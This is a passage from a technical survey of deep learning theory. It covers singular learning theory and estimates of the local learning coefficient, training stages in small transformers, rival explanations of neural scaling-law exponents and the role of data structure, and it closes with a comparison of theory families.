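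Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this prediction on a network small enough to calculate the coefficients exactly. The network compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature has an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon represents five of the six features, with a loss of 0.0687 and a coefficient of 7. The hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficient is 1.5 higher because the sixth feature fixes three more parameters, each of which adds ½.

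The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is strong evidence for the formula in a network with 18 parameters. Below 400 examples, they could not classify the samples reliably and did not expect the formula to be accurate.

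They also ran stochastic gradient descent 400 times. The loss plateaued at the values of the known polygon solutions, and lower plateaus had higher estimated coefficients. But gradient descent never went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that transition occurred in the posterior. Chen and colleagues therefore propose the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, that every transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior, though a transition in the posterior need not occur in training. Most of the training transitions they observed fitted this hypothesis, and two were inconclusive.

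### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Without an exact value, researchers estimate the local coefficient by disturbing the trained weights w* and measuring how much the loss rises. They draw nearby weights w with a density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss and γ controls how strongly it pulls the weights towards w*. The estimate is

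λ̂ = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)]

The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/ln n. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 10.9.

A bowl-shaped loss shows why this works. If the pull is weak, each curved direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), which adds ½ to the estimate, while flat directions add nothing. In general, a direction with curvature μ adds ½μ/(μ + α), where α = γ/(nβ). The estimate for a bowl is therefore half the effective dimensionality that Wilson uses to explain double descent. The estimate can differ from that value only if the loss is not bowl-shaped.

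Lau and colleagues draw the samples by taking small-batch gradient steps and adding random noise and the pull towards w*. In their tests on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimator closely matched the exact coefficients. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that, on a small ReLU network, its estimates agreed with those from a slower, standard sampler that uses the whole dataset.

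The sampler's settings need to be chosen carefully. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on linear networks and found that those with adaptive step sizes gave the best estimates. Researchers often choose β by trial and error. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) set nβ to 30 for small regression transformers after a calibration sweep. It ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

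Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. This fits the theory, but as with flat minima, a lower coefficient may not be the cause of the higher accuracy. An advantage of the true coefficient over sharpness is that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so rescaling the weights of a ReLU network cannot change it.

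### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout training. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the network at the same times. Their language model had two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, and its training divided into five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases. In the third and fourth stages it developed *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

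A transformer with about 50,000 parameters learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. At first it gave the best answer possible without using the examples, then it learned to use them, and later it specialised in the kinds of problem common in its training data. In this model, standard measures of the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between these stages. Other training runs divided into similar stages.

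Most of the stages therefore correspond to real changes inside the networks, many of which are hard to see in the loss curve. Support for the Bayesian explanation is weaker. Hoogland and colleagues describe the connection between the posterior and training as an analogy, and they applied the estimator to networks that had not reached a minimum, where the coefficient is not strictly defined. The estimate also fell in some stages, whereas the simple competition between loss and complexity predicts a rise.

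### Language models with billions of parameters

The largest tests use the Pythia models, which have checkpoints saved throughout training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected the coefficient to description length. They proved that there is a code for the model and n examples that is longer than the ideal code for the data by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n nats plus a bounded amount. A less formal argument suggests that a model with a higher coefficient should need more bits per weight.

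They tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). This is useful evidence that the estimates measure something real, but both quantities grew during training, so part of the fit may reflect a shared trend.

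Other researchers use related sampling methods to study what individual parts of a model do. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measured how the parts of Pythia-14M responded to small changes in the data. It found 510 interpretable groups of text patterns, about half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same measurements to look for changes to the training data that would produce a desired internal structure.

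Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran the most thorough test of the estimator itself. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets, using all 154 checkpoints and the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other blocks). They first disabled components and measured the effect to identify 26 that carry out the task.

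They then ran the usual sampler on a selection of components and on the whole model. Under standard settings, all 48 chains ended outside the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, typically after moving the weights by three to seven times their normal size. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, which is impossible for a true coefficient. This was partly because the model was not at a minimum for this task, so the sampler improved it. A stronger pull did not help, because keeping the weights in the region took about 7,000 times the standard pull, which outweighed the influence of the loss.

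Ji and colleagues therefore forced the samples to stay in the region. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic, and corrections beyond its ordinary curvature changed the estimate by well under 1 per cent. The estimate also did not show the plateau expected of a true coefficient. Calculations from the measured curvature gave an estimate roughly 15 times larger when they made the sampling a hundred times more sensitive to the loss.

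These results support a commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, who suspected that the estimates might not be close to the real coefficient. Lau and colleagues did not prove that sampling with a pull towards w* recovers the same coefficient as sampling inside a small ball. The usual reply is that relative values can still be informative, and the rounding experiment supports this. But rounding also moves the weights a finite distance, so a sampler that moves far from w* could predict how well a model tolerates rounding without measuring its local coefficient.

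The measurements still have some practical use. At the last checkpoint, ranking components by their estimates gave a correlation of 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of disabling them. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, and Ji and colleagues studied just one model and one synthetic task.

### The case for a general theory

Murfet mainly argues that many central theorems of statistics assume regular models, so a Bayesian theory of neural networks must be proved without that assumption. Hoogland calls singular learning theory "a non-negotiable prerequisite for any theory of deep learning" and hopes it may lead to a grand unified theory of scaling. Both also point to physics, where a few critical points of an energy function often determine how a large system behaves.

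Singular learning theory fully subsumes the BIC. The BIC follows from the free-energy formula when λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the conditions for a regular model show when the BIC fails. The formula also predicts sudden switches between solutions, which the BIC does not, and Chen and colleagues observed one at about the predicted sample size. But the BIC is a tool for choosing statistical models, so subsuming it does not unify the partial theories of deep learning.

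Stepwise learning is the most promising candidate for further unification. Lau and colleagues note that theorists have had to devise a new measure of complexity for each model of stepwise learning, and suggest that free energy could replace these measures. But it would not replace the theories' predictions of when a network learns each component, because the free-energy formula includes the number of examples but not the training time. The symmetry proposal cannot predict this timing either.

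### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

Hoogland's own biggest doubt is whether Bayesian inference has much to do with gradient descent. A posterior assigns probability to every region of parameter space, however hard it is to reach, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), small-batch training would sample from a posterior-like distribution if the noise in its gradients were the same everywhere and in every direction, but in real networks the noise varies with both position and direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that training at a suitable constant learning rate can approximate the posterior around a single optimum, but this doesn't determine which of several distant solutions training will reach.

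In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) estimated, for several standard networks and datasets, how often training to zero error produced a particular function and how probable that function was under the Bayesian posterior. The two probabilities correlated closely, and training mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with high posterior probability. They concluded that gradient descent behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", with smaller differences that depend on the training method.

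This is the best evidence that Bayesian results matter for ordinary training. But it compares whole functions, whereas the local coefficient describes the neighbourhood of one set of weights. Many distant sets of weights can produce the same function. The later experiment by Chen and colleagues compared regions of parameter space and found a clear exception, since training never switched from pentagon to hexagon. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of the theory expects the posterior probabilities of regions to govern the statistics of training to a significant degree, but accepts that this work remains to be done.

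### Large networks and limited data

The free-energy formula is most accurate when n is large, but overparameterised networks have fewer training examples than parameters. Another commenter on the same post guesses that such networks already generalise at sample sizes where the terms assumed to be minor still outweigh λ ln n. Defenders reply that physicists routinely apply such expansions to finite systems, and that only experiments can show where they work. Hoogland adds that n is very large when a model is trained on a few trillion tokens.

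The formula works well in the two-weight example. With the average loss and a uniform prior, the exact free energies at 10,000 examples are 3.0 for the product loss and 9.5 for the regular one, while the leading terms give 2.4 and 9.2. The formula is less reliable for larger networks. In a regular model, every parameter contributes to the remainder as well as to the main penalty, and ln n grows slowly, from 9.2 at ten thousand examples to only 29.9 at ten trillion. A large dataset therefore does not by itself guarantee that the remainder is negligible.

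Any smooth prior that is positive near the solutions gives the same λ and m, so the leading terms are the same whether the prior favours small or large weights. But the scale of the initial weights, which plays a similar role in training, helps determine whether a network learns features. The critical commenter argues that a good account of Bayesian networks should distinguish between such priors.

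### Does a low coefficient mean good generalisation?

Even if training did follow the posterior, a preference for some solutions would not explain why those solutions generalise. Joar Skalse raised this criticism in 2023, and Lau and colleagues answered with an example that largely concedes it. Take a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ is a table of random values. If f₁ is correct, the loss near w = 1 is proportional to (w − 1)², so the coefficient is ½. If f₂ is correct, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶, so the coefficient is 1/16. With 10,000 examples the penalties are 4.6 and 0.6, and the model favours the random table. The coefficient measures how easily a particular model represents a function, and this need not match any independent notion of simplicity.

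The theory does include a result about generalisation. The expected test loss of Bayesian prediction exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/n. With 10 million examples, a regular model with a million parameters would have an excess of 0.05, while a singular model with λ = 10,000 would have an excess of 0.001. This shows that a huge model can generalise well, which many theorists once doubted. But the result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not to those of a single trained network, and researchers cannot yet calculate λ for realistic networks and data. The result therefore does not explain why λ would be low for natural images or text.

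Lau and colleagues suspect that their example is unrepresentative because its weights only blend two ready-made functions, whereas a network's weights define the computation itself, much like a program's source code. If they are right, low coefficients might correspond to simple functions across a broad class of networks. They offer this as a direction for research and have not proved it.

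## Scaling laws and the structure of data

The learning coefficient depends partly on the training data, and nobody can yet calculate it for real text or images. Scaling laws are easier for theorists to study. These empirical power laws relate a model's loss to its number of parameters N, number of training tokens D, or training compute C. Several theories imply such laws, but they differ on what determines the exponents.

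### The measured laws

The most common formula for language models is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset are, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Engineers fit all five constants to measured losses. Training takes about C = 6ND operations if the model sees each token once, so engineers can use the fitted constants to work out how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

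Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation used in training. With 100 times the computation, the best model would be 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times the data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times the computation, each would grow about tenfold. People usually call this result the Chinchilla law, after the model the DeepMind team trained with it.

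*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced both results with transformers of only two layers. Model size grew as C^0.74 when the parameter count excluded the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token. When the count included them, model size and data grew at nearly the same rate. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the two groups counted parameters.

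The groups also reported different exponents for data, 0.095 and 0.28. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Kaplan's value is too low because the fit left out E. For example, if the true loss is 2 + x^(−1/3), it falls from 3 to 2.1 as x rises from 1 to 1,000. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.33.

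Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and obtained E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07, or 1.97 nats per token. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that the best model size and amount of data grow at the same rate only if α and β are equal.

Recent work confirms that such laws extrapolate well but finds faults in the formula. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fitted a law to small models whose neurons communicate in pulses, then trained a model with ten times more computation than any of them. The predicted loss was 2.74 and the measured loss was 2.76. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when a model has very little or very much data for its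 size. They attribute these errors to the assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently, and add an exponent for the interaction between them.

### Why exponents are a demanding test

Many mechanisms produce a power law, so deriving one is weak evidence for a theory. Predicting the exponent from measurements made without looking at the loss curve is much harder, and Simon and colleagues call this a decisive test of any theory of scaling. The exponent also matters in practice. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 10 times as much data if the exponent is 0.3, and about 100 times as much if it is 0.15.

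The test depends on the measured exponents, which are less certain than the smooth curves suggest. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted a separate data exponent for each model size in the Chinchilla data, and the values ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. This fit was much better than the one with a single exponent, but it used many more free parameters. The results were also sensitive to the range of data included. This dataset could therefore be used to support both a theory that predicts 0.33 and one that predicts 0.4.

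### Dimension, spectra and skills

Some explanations start from the geometry of the data. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and a photograph can change in relatively few ways while still looking natural. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed that such data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of dimension d. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, each with width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the error within a patch is proportional to its width to the power s, where s measures how smooth the target is, the error falls as N^(−s/d).

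*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a similar formula whose exponent includes another factor for how well the network reuses its parameters. For squared-error loss the exponent doubles, so with s = 2 it would be 0.4 for 10-dimensional data and 0.2 for 20-dimensional data. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious manifold. The explanation is therefore more plausible for images than for language.

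Kernel regression leads to a different explanation. The learnabilities of a kernel's eigenfunctions add up to the number of examples n, so if the eigenvalues decline as a power law, the regression learns a number of eigenfunctions roughly proportional to n. If the k-th eigenfunction's share of the target is proportional to k^(−1.3), the part the regression misses is proportional to n^(−0.3), unless the target is very smooth compared with the kernel. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved a related model with random features and predicted that the loss levels off when the power law in the data's spectrum ends.

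In the experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the trained network had a larger exponent than its kernels on the same images, so a spectrum measured with a fixed kernel can't be the whole explanation.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many discrete skills, starting with the most useful. One skill might be closing a bracket, and another completing a well-known quotation. Suppose a fraction of the text proportional to k^(−1.3) requires the k-th skill, and each missing skill costs the same amount of loss wherever the text requires it. A model that has learned the N most common skills then has a remaining loss of

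Σ k^(−1.3) over all k > N ≈ N^(−0.3)/0.3

Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, learning ten times more skills halves the loss:

| Skills learned | Share of reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 5% |

If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, this gives a parameter exponent of 0.3. The data exponent is smaller. If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, a model trained on D tokens can learn skills up to a rank proportional to D^(1/1.3), and the loss falls as D^(−0.3/1.3), or D^(−0.23). By the same reasoning, a parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26. The refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.37 is higher than both values, but the fits are uncertain enough that this is only mild evidence against this simple version.

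The same argument applies to training time, and it shows how stepwise learning can produce a smooth loss curve. Suppose the k-th component of a task takes time proportional to k^a to learn and adds an amount proportional to k^(−b) to the loss until it is learned. By time t the network has learned about the first t^(1/a) components, so the loss falls as t^(−(b−1)/a). *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives a law of this form for networks that depend quadratically on their weights, and calculates both exponents from power laws in the data.

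The kernel and skills explanations are mathematically similar. Both rank the parts of a task by importance and assume that a model learns the most important parts first. Theorists have proved that the skills explanation holds for several artificial tasks, including one that combines many parity problems. To show that it holds for real text, they would have to identify the skills and measure their frequencies without using the loss curve they want to explain.

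### Features that share neurons

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed in 2025 that a model's width limits its loss because the model represents many more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and the toy network that represented six features with two numbers is a small example. Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m on average, so doubling the width halves it. If the loss is proportional to this interference, the loss also falls as 1/m.

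*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that this exponent stays the same for a wide range of feature frequencies, which change only the coefficient. Manifold and skills theories instead predict that different data give different exponents.

Width can also limit the loss in a way that does depend on the data. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random embeddings of limited width. The paper assumes Zipf's law, under which a token's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Its formula for the loss depends on the width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and it closely matched experiments on two collections of English text. This result does not strictly contradict the previous one, because a model with fixed embeddings cannot arrange its features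 to reduce interference.

### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made the most direct attempt so far to predict an exponent from measured properties of text. They argue that more data helps mainly because it lets a model use words from further back. Their derivation has three steps:

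1. Tokens n places apart are correlated, and the strength of the correlation falls as n^(−β). (This β is a property of the text, unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula.)
2. In a dataset of P tokens, random sampling produces false correlations of size P^(−1/2). A model can learn only from correlations stronger than this, so the furthest useful distance, or horizon, grows as P^(1/2β).
3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its final value as n^(−γ). Substituting the horizon for n gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/2β).

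They measured β by counting how often pairs of tokens occur at each distance. Measuring γ is harder because long contexts almost never repeat, so they used the losses of well-trained models as estimates of the uncertainty. They applied the method to TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
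| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent γ/2β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Extra data needed to double the horizon | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Extra data needed to halve the excess loss | 42 times | 136 times |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on datasets of different sizes, with models large enough that only the data limited performance. The learning curves were consistent with the predicted exponents, and they had not adjusted any constant to fit the curves.

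The theory also makes a more detailed prediction, that the loss curves for all context lengths n should coincide once the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the dataset size is divided by n^(2β). The curves did coincide, and for the GPT-2-style models on TinyStories the match became visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range. This is stronger evidence than the exponents alone, because a theory could get one slope right by luck.

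The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the tokens within its horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining errors fell faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, so the formula is a prediction about deep networks as well as text.

There are several reasons for caution. The estimate of γ comes from trained networks, though it hardly changed with the architecture, and other kinds of models gave similar curves. The predictions for the two datasets differ by 0.044, only about 1.5 times their combined uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the exponent varies with the text. The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of over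 100,000 tokens.

The collapse also treats the irreducible loss as negligible, since it rescales the whole loss. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting this constant considerably lowers fitted exponents. The fitting method could therefore explain part of the gap between the predicted exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 and the Chinchilla value of about 0.3.

### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the loss require power laws in the data. They generated sequences by random walks on a network of 8,192 nodes with about 50,000 random links, choosing among the links at each node with equal probability. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the frequencies of the steps between them followed a power law. Two-layer transformers were trained to predict the next node, and their loss still fell as a power law in both model size and the amount of data.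 A power law fitted these results much better than an exponential curve.

Sampling error explains part of this result. Estimating the probabilities by counting steps gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D, so an exponent of 1 needs no special structure in the data. Sampling error does not explain the transformers' data exponent of 0.75.

They then made the data gradually more like natural language. The intermediate datasets were sequences with the same word-pair frequencies as English, and texts written by very small transformers:

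| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs from English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data therefore strongly affect the parameter exponent, even though scaling laws do not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might instead develop in the network's internal activations, but they did not test this.

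The reported parameter exponent for natural text was about 0.50 under μP and 0.35 under the standard scaling. If this holds for larger models, the exponent depends on the training method as well as the data. However, the μP models also had shorter contexts and smaller batches, so the difference may not be due to μP alone.

### A universal exponent of one third

Liu and colleagues found a mechanism that depends even less on the data. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In most contexts only a few tokens are likely, so the model needs large differences between scores to match the correct distribution.

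Let b be the overall scale of the scores. In the simplest version of the theory, the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase b. Most of the remaining loss then comes from contexts in which the top two candidates nearly tie, and the share of such contexts is proportional to 1/b. The slope of a loss proportional to 1/b is proportional to 1/b², so under gradient flow

db/dt ∝ 1/b²

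The solution is b ∝ t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Halving the loss therefore requires training for eight times as long, whatever the text is about. This power law holds only while b is large but still well below its final value. If the correct distribution is nearly flat, the loss falls roughly exponentially instead.

Liu and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. They measured time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps and fitted a separate constant for the loss that longer training would not remove. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

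The agreement is close, but the simplest version of the theory does not describe all of training. The scale of Pythia's scores grew at about the predicted rate at first and then stopped, while the loss continued to follow the one-third law. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights. They saw the same behaviour in a toy model with weight decay but had only a heuristic explanation for it. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the theory to the softmax functions inside attention layers.

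Liu and Gore combine this law with two others. Width m contributes 1/m through superposition. Depth ℓ contributes 1/ℓ, because different layers make similar corrections and their errors average out. The full formula is

L = L₀ + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

where L₀ is the irreducible loss. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). When a model sees each token only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is also 1/3. With the best division of computation between size and data, the loss falls as C^(−1/6), and halving the reducible part takes 64 times more computation.

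This formula fitted the data from Chinchilla and from another model family, Farseer. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents before fitting, so the results show that these values are compatible with the data but do not rule out others. They also left out models with too little training, because the formula should not apply to them. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker than the evidence for the time term, since the Pythia models cover only a limited range of sizes.

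### Does the optimiser change the exponent?

If softmax sets the exponent, a better optimiser should lower the loss curve without making it steeper. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found this for three optimisers. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon and 2.01 times as much as a modified Muon, but all three had nearly the same exponent, about 0.05. The fit left out the irreducible loss, so this value does not contradict an exponent of 1/6.

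In theory, the effect can be larger. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of memorising associations where the frequency of the k-th group of facts is proportional to k^(−1.3), the loss under gradient descent falls no faster than T^(−0.23) over T steps. The discrete-skills calculation gives the same exponent for data. With Muon, the loss falls roughly as T^(−2), because the gap in learning speed between common and rare facts is smaller than under gradient descent.

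Nothing so dramatic has appeared in language models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes conflicting measurements. In one, Muon matched AdamW at large scale with 52 per cent of the computation. In another, its speed advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more basic possibility that the power law in model size would disappear altogether if engineers could find the best possible optimiser for each size. Small models often do worse because training fails to find good weights, even though they exist.

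### Which explanations survive

The random-walk results show that a power law in the loss doesn't always come from a power law in the data. Each of the proposed mechanisms may still operate where its assumptions hold. The manifold explanation is the least convincing for text, and fixed-kernel spectra give the wrong exponents for networks that learn features.

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory and the one-third law may both be correct, because they describe different experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of text when data were the only limit, whereas Liu and colleagues tracked the loss over time in models that were still improving with each new batch. Liu and Gore suggest that the two could also apply at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, so the softmax has little effect on the exponent, which is determined by the structure of the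 data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the loss follows the one-third law.

This order would be surprising if the two sources of error simply added up. If they contribute equally at some point, then with 1,000 times more data and training, the one-third term falls to 10 per cent of its value, but a term with exponent 0.185 falls only to 28 per cent. The term that falls more slowly, which depends on the text, should therefore dominate in the largest models. A good test would be to train otherwise identical models, in a single pass, on texts with very different values of γ/2β. If the exponents stayed near 1/3, the statistics of language would affect only the coefficients at that scale.

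Some evidence from outside language already suggests that data can change related exponents. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studied models that classify the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Without pretraining, the best model size and amount of data grew at similar rates as computation increased. After pretraining on a mixture of simulated collisions, most of the extra computation was better spent on data. The fixed exponents proposed by Liu and Gore would make model size and data grow at the same rate, though their argument concerns language models.

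### The case for a theory of data

Some researchers conclude that the missing theory is mainly a theory of data. The basic argument comes from the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the inputs are the eight possible strings of three bits, and a learner has seen the correct labels, 0 or 1, for five of them. There are eight ways to label the other three. If all eight are equally likely, each unseen label is as likely to be 0 as 1, so every learning method, including a neural network, is right half the time on average on those three strings.

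Many real tasks share regularities, so they are not an even sample of all possible labellings. Simon and colleagues list several of these regularities, including Zipf's law in text and power-law spectra in images and sound. Different architectures often reach similar results on the same data. For example, two image generators, a transformer and a convolutional network, produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This suggests that the data determine much of what a network learns.

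Hierarchy may be the most important shared regularity. A sentence contains phrases, which contain words, and an image of a face contains eyes, which contain edges. Theorists model this with a tree. A symbol at the top produces several symbols below it according to random rules, each of those produces more, and the bottom row is the text or image.

A tree also explains why correlations in text can persist over long distances. Suppose that each symbol produces two others, and that every step along a branch multiplies the correlation by 0.71. Two tokens n places apart typically have a common ancestor about log₂ n levels up, so doubling the distance adds two steps to the path between them and halves the correlation. In a simple chain, where each token depends only on the previous one, every extra place multiplies the correlation by 0.71:

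| Distance | Correlation in the tree | Correlation in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.0000000002 |

The tree gives a power law with β = 1, close to the values Cagnetta and colleagues measured in real text. They also cite earlier work showing that correlations between short strings and later tokens can be enough to recover the whole hidden tree. This is one reason a model trained only to predict the next token might learn grammar.

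Structure in the data helps only a learner that can use it. Kernel methods and shallow networks fail to learn even simple hierarchical data efficiently, while deep networks succeed. Among deep networks, convolutional ones can learn some artificial hierarchies from less data than transformers because they apply the same weights at every position. The scaling exponent therefore depends on how well the learner's inductive bias matches the data.

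Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. The most successful predictions so far combine the two. Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves from the covariance of the data and a kernel's formula, and Cagnetta and colleagues used two statistics of the text and an assumption about how deep networks learn. Nobody yet knows which statistics would be enough to make such predictions for a large model trained on everything from poetry to computer code.

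## How the theories fit together and where they conflict

The seven families of theory mostly answer different questions, so a success for one is seldom a defeat for another.

| Family | Question | What it predicts | Regime | Best test | Fate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | What does a network learn if its features stay fixed? | Test error for a given amount of data | Lazy training | Learning curves on image datasets, calculated from data statistics | One limit in a larger family, but still the best source of error formulas |
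| Feature-learning width limits | How should training change with width? | Best learning rate for a wide network | Growing width, fixed number of steps | Settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter model found with a 40-million-parameter one | Contain the kernel and mean-field limits |
| Linear networks, stepwise learning, symmetry | In what order does a network learn? | Timing of drops in the loss; conserved quantities | Small initial weights, tiny steps | Calculated loss curve for modular addition | Symmetry explains the conservation laws, but not the learning curves |
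| Edge of stability | What path does training take with large steps? | Sharpness and the smoothed path | Full-batch training | Central flow on six architectures | Contains gradient flow; small batches remain open |
| Bounds and compression | How high can the test error be? | An upper limit on test error | Models with short descriptions | Meaningful bounds for large language models | Description-length bounds survive; the information bottleneck's causal claim does not |
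| Singular learning theory | Which solutions does the Bayesian posterior favour? | Learning coefficient; jumps in the posterior | Bayesian inference with much data | Switch from pentagon to hexagon at the predicted sample size | Contains the BIC; the link to training is unproved |
| Scaling laws and data | How fast does loss fall with size and data? | Scaling exponents | Large models and datasets | Data exponents calculated from text statistics | Several rival explanations |

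Most of these theories rely on some quantity becoming very large or very small. Combining two theories often means taking two limits at once, and the result can depend on how one takes them.

### When the order of limits matters

Consider a plain network, without residual connections, that has L linear layers of n neurons. If each weight has a variance of 1/n, the average squared length of the signal stays the same from layer to layer. But each layer also multiplies the squared length by a random factor, which for 1,000 neurons typically differs from 1 by 4.5 per cent. Over many layers these factors compound. The logarithm of the final squared length has a mean of about −L/n and a variance of about 2L/n, so the result depends on the ratio of depth to width:

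| Depth divided by width | Layers at a width of 1,000 | Median squared length, starting from 1 | Typical random factor, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 87 |

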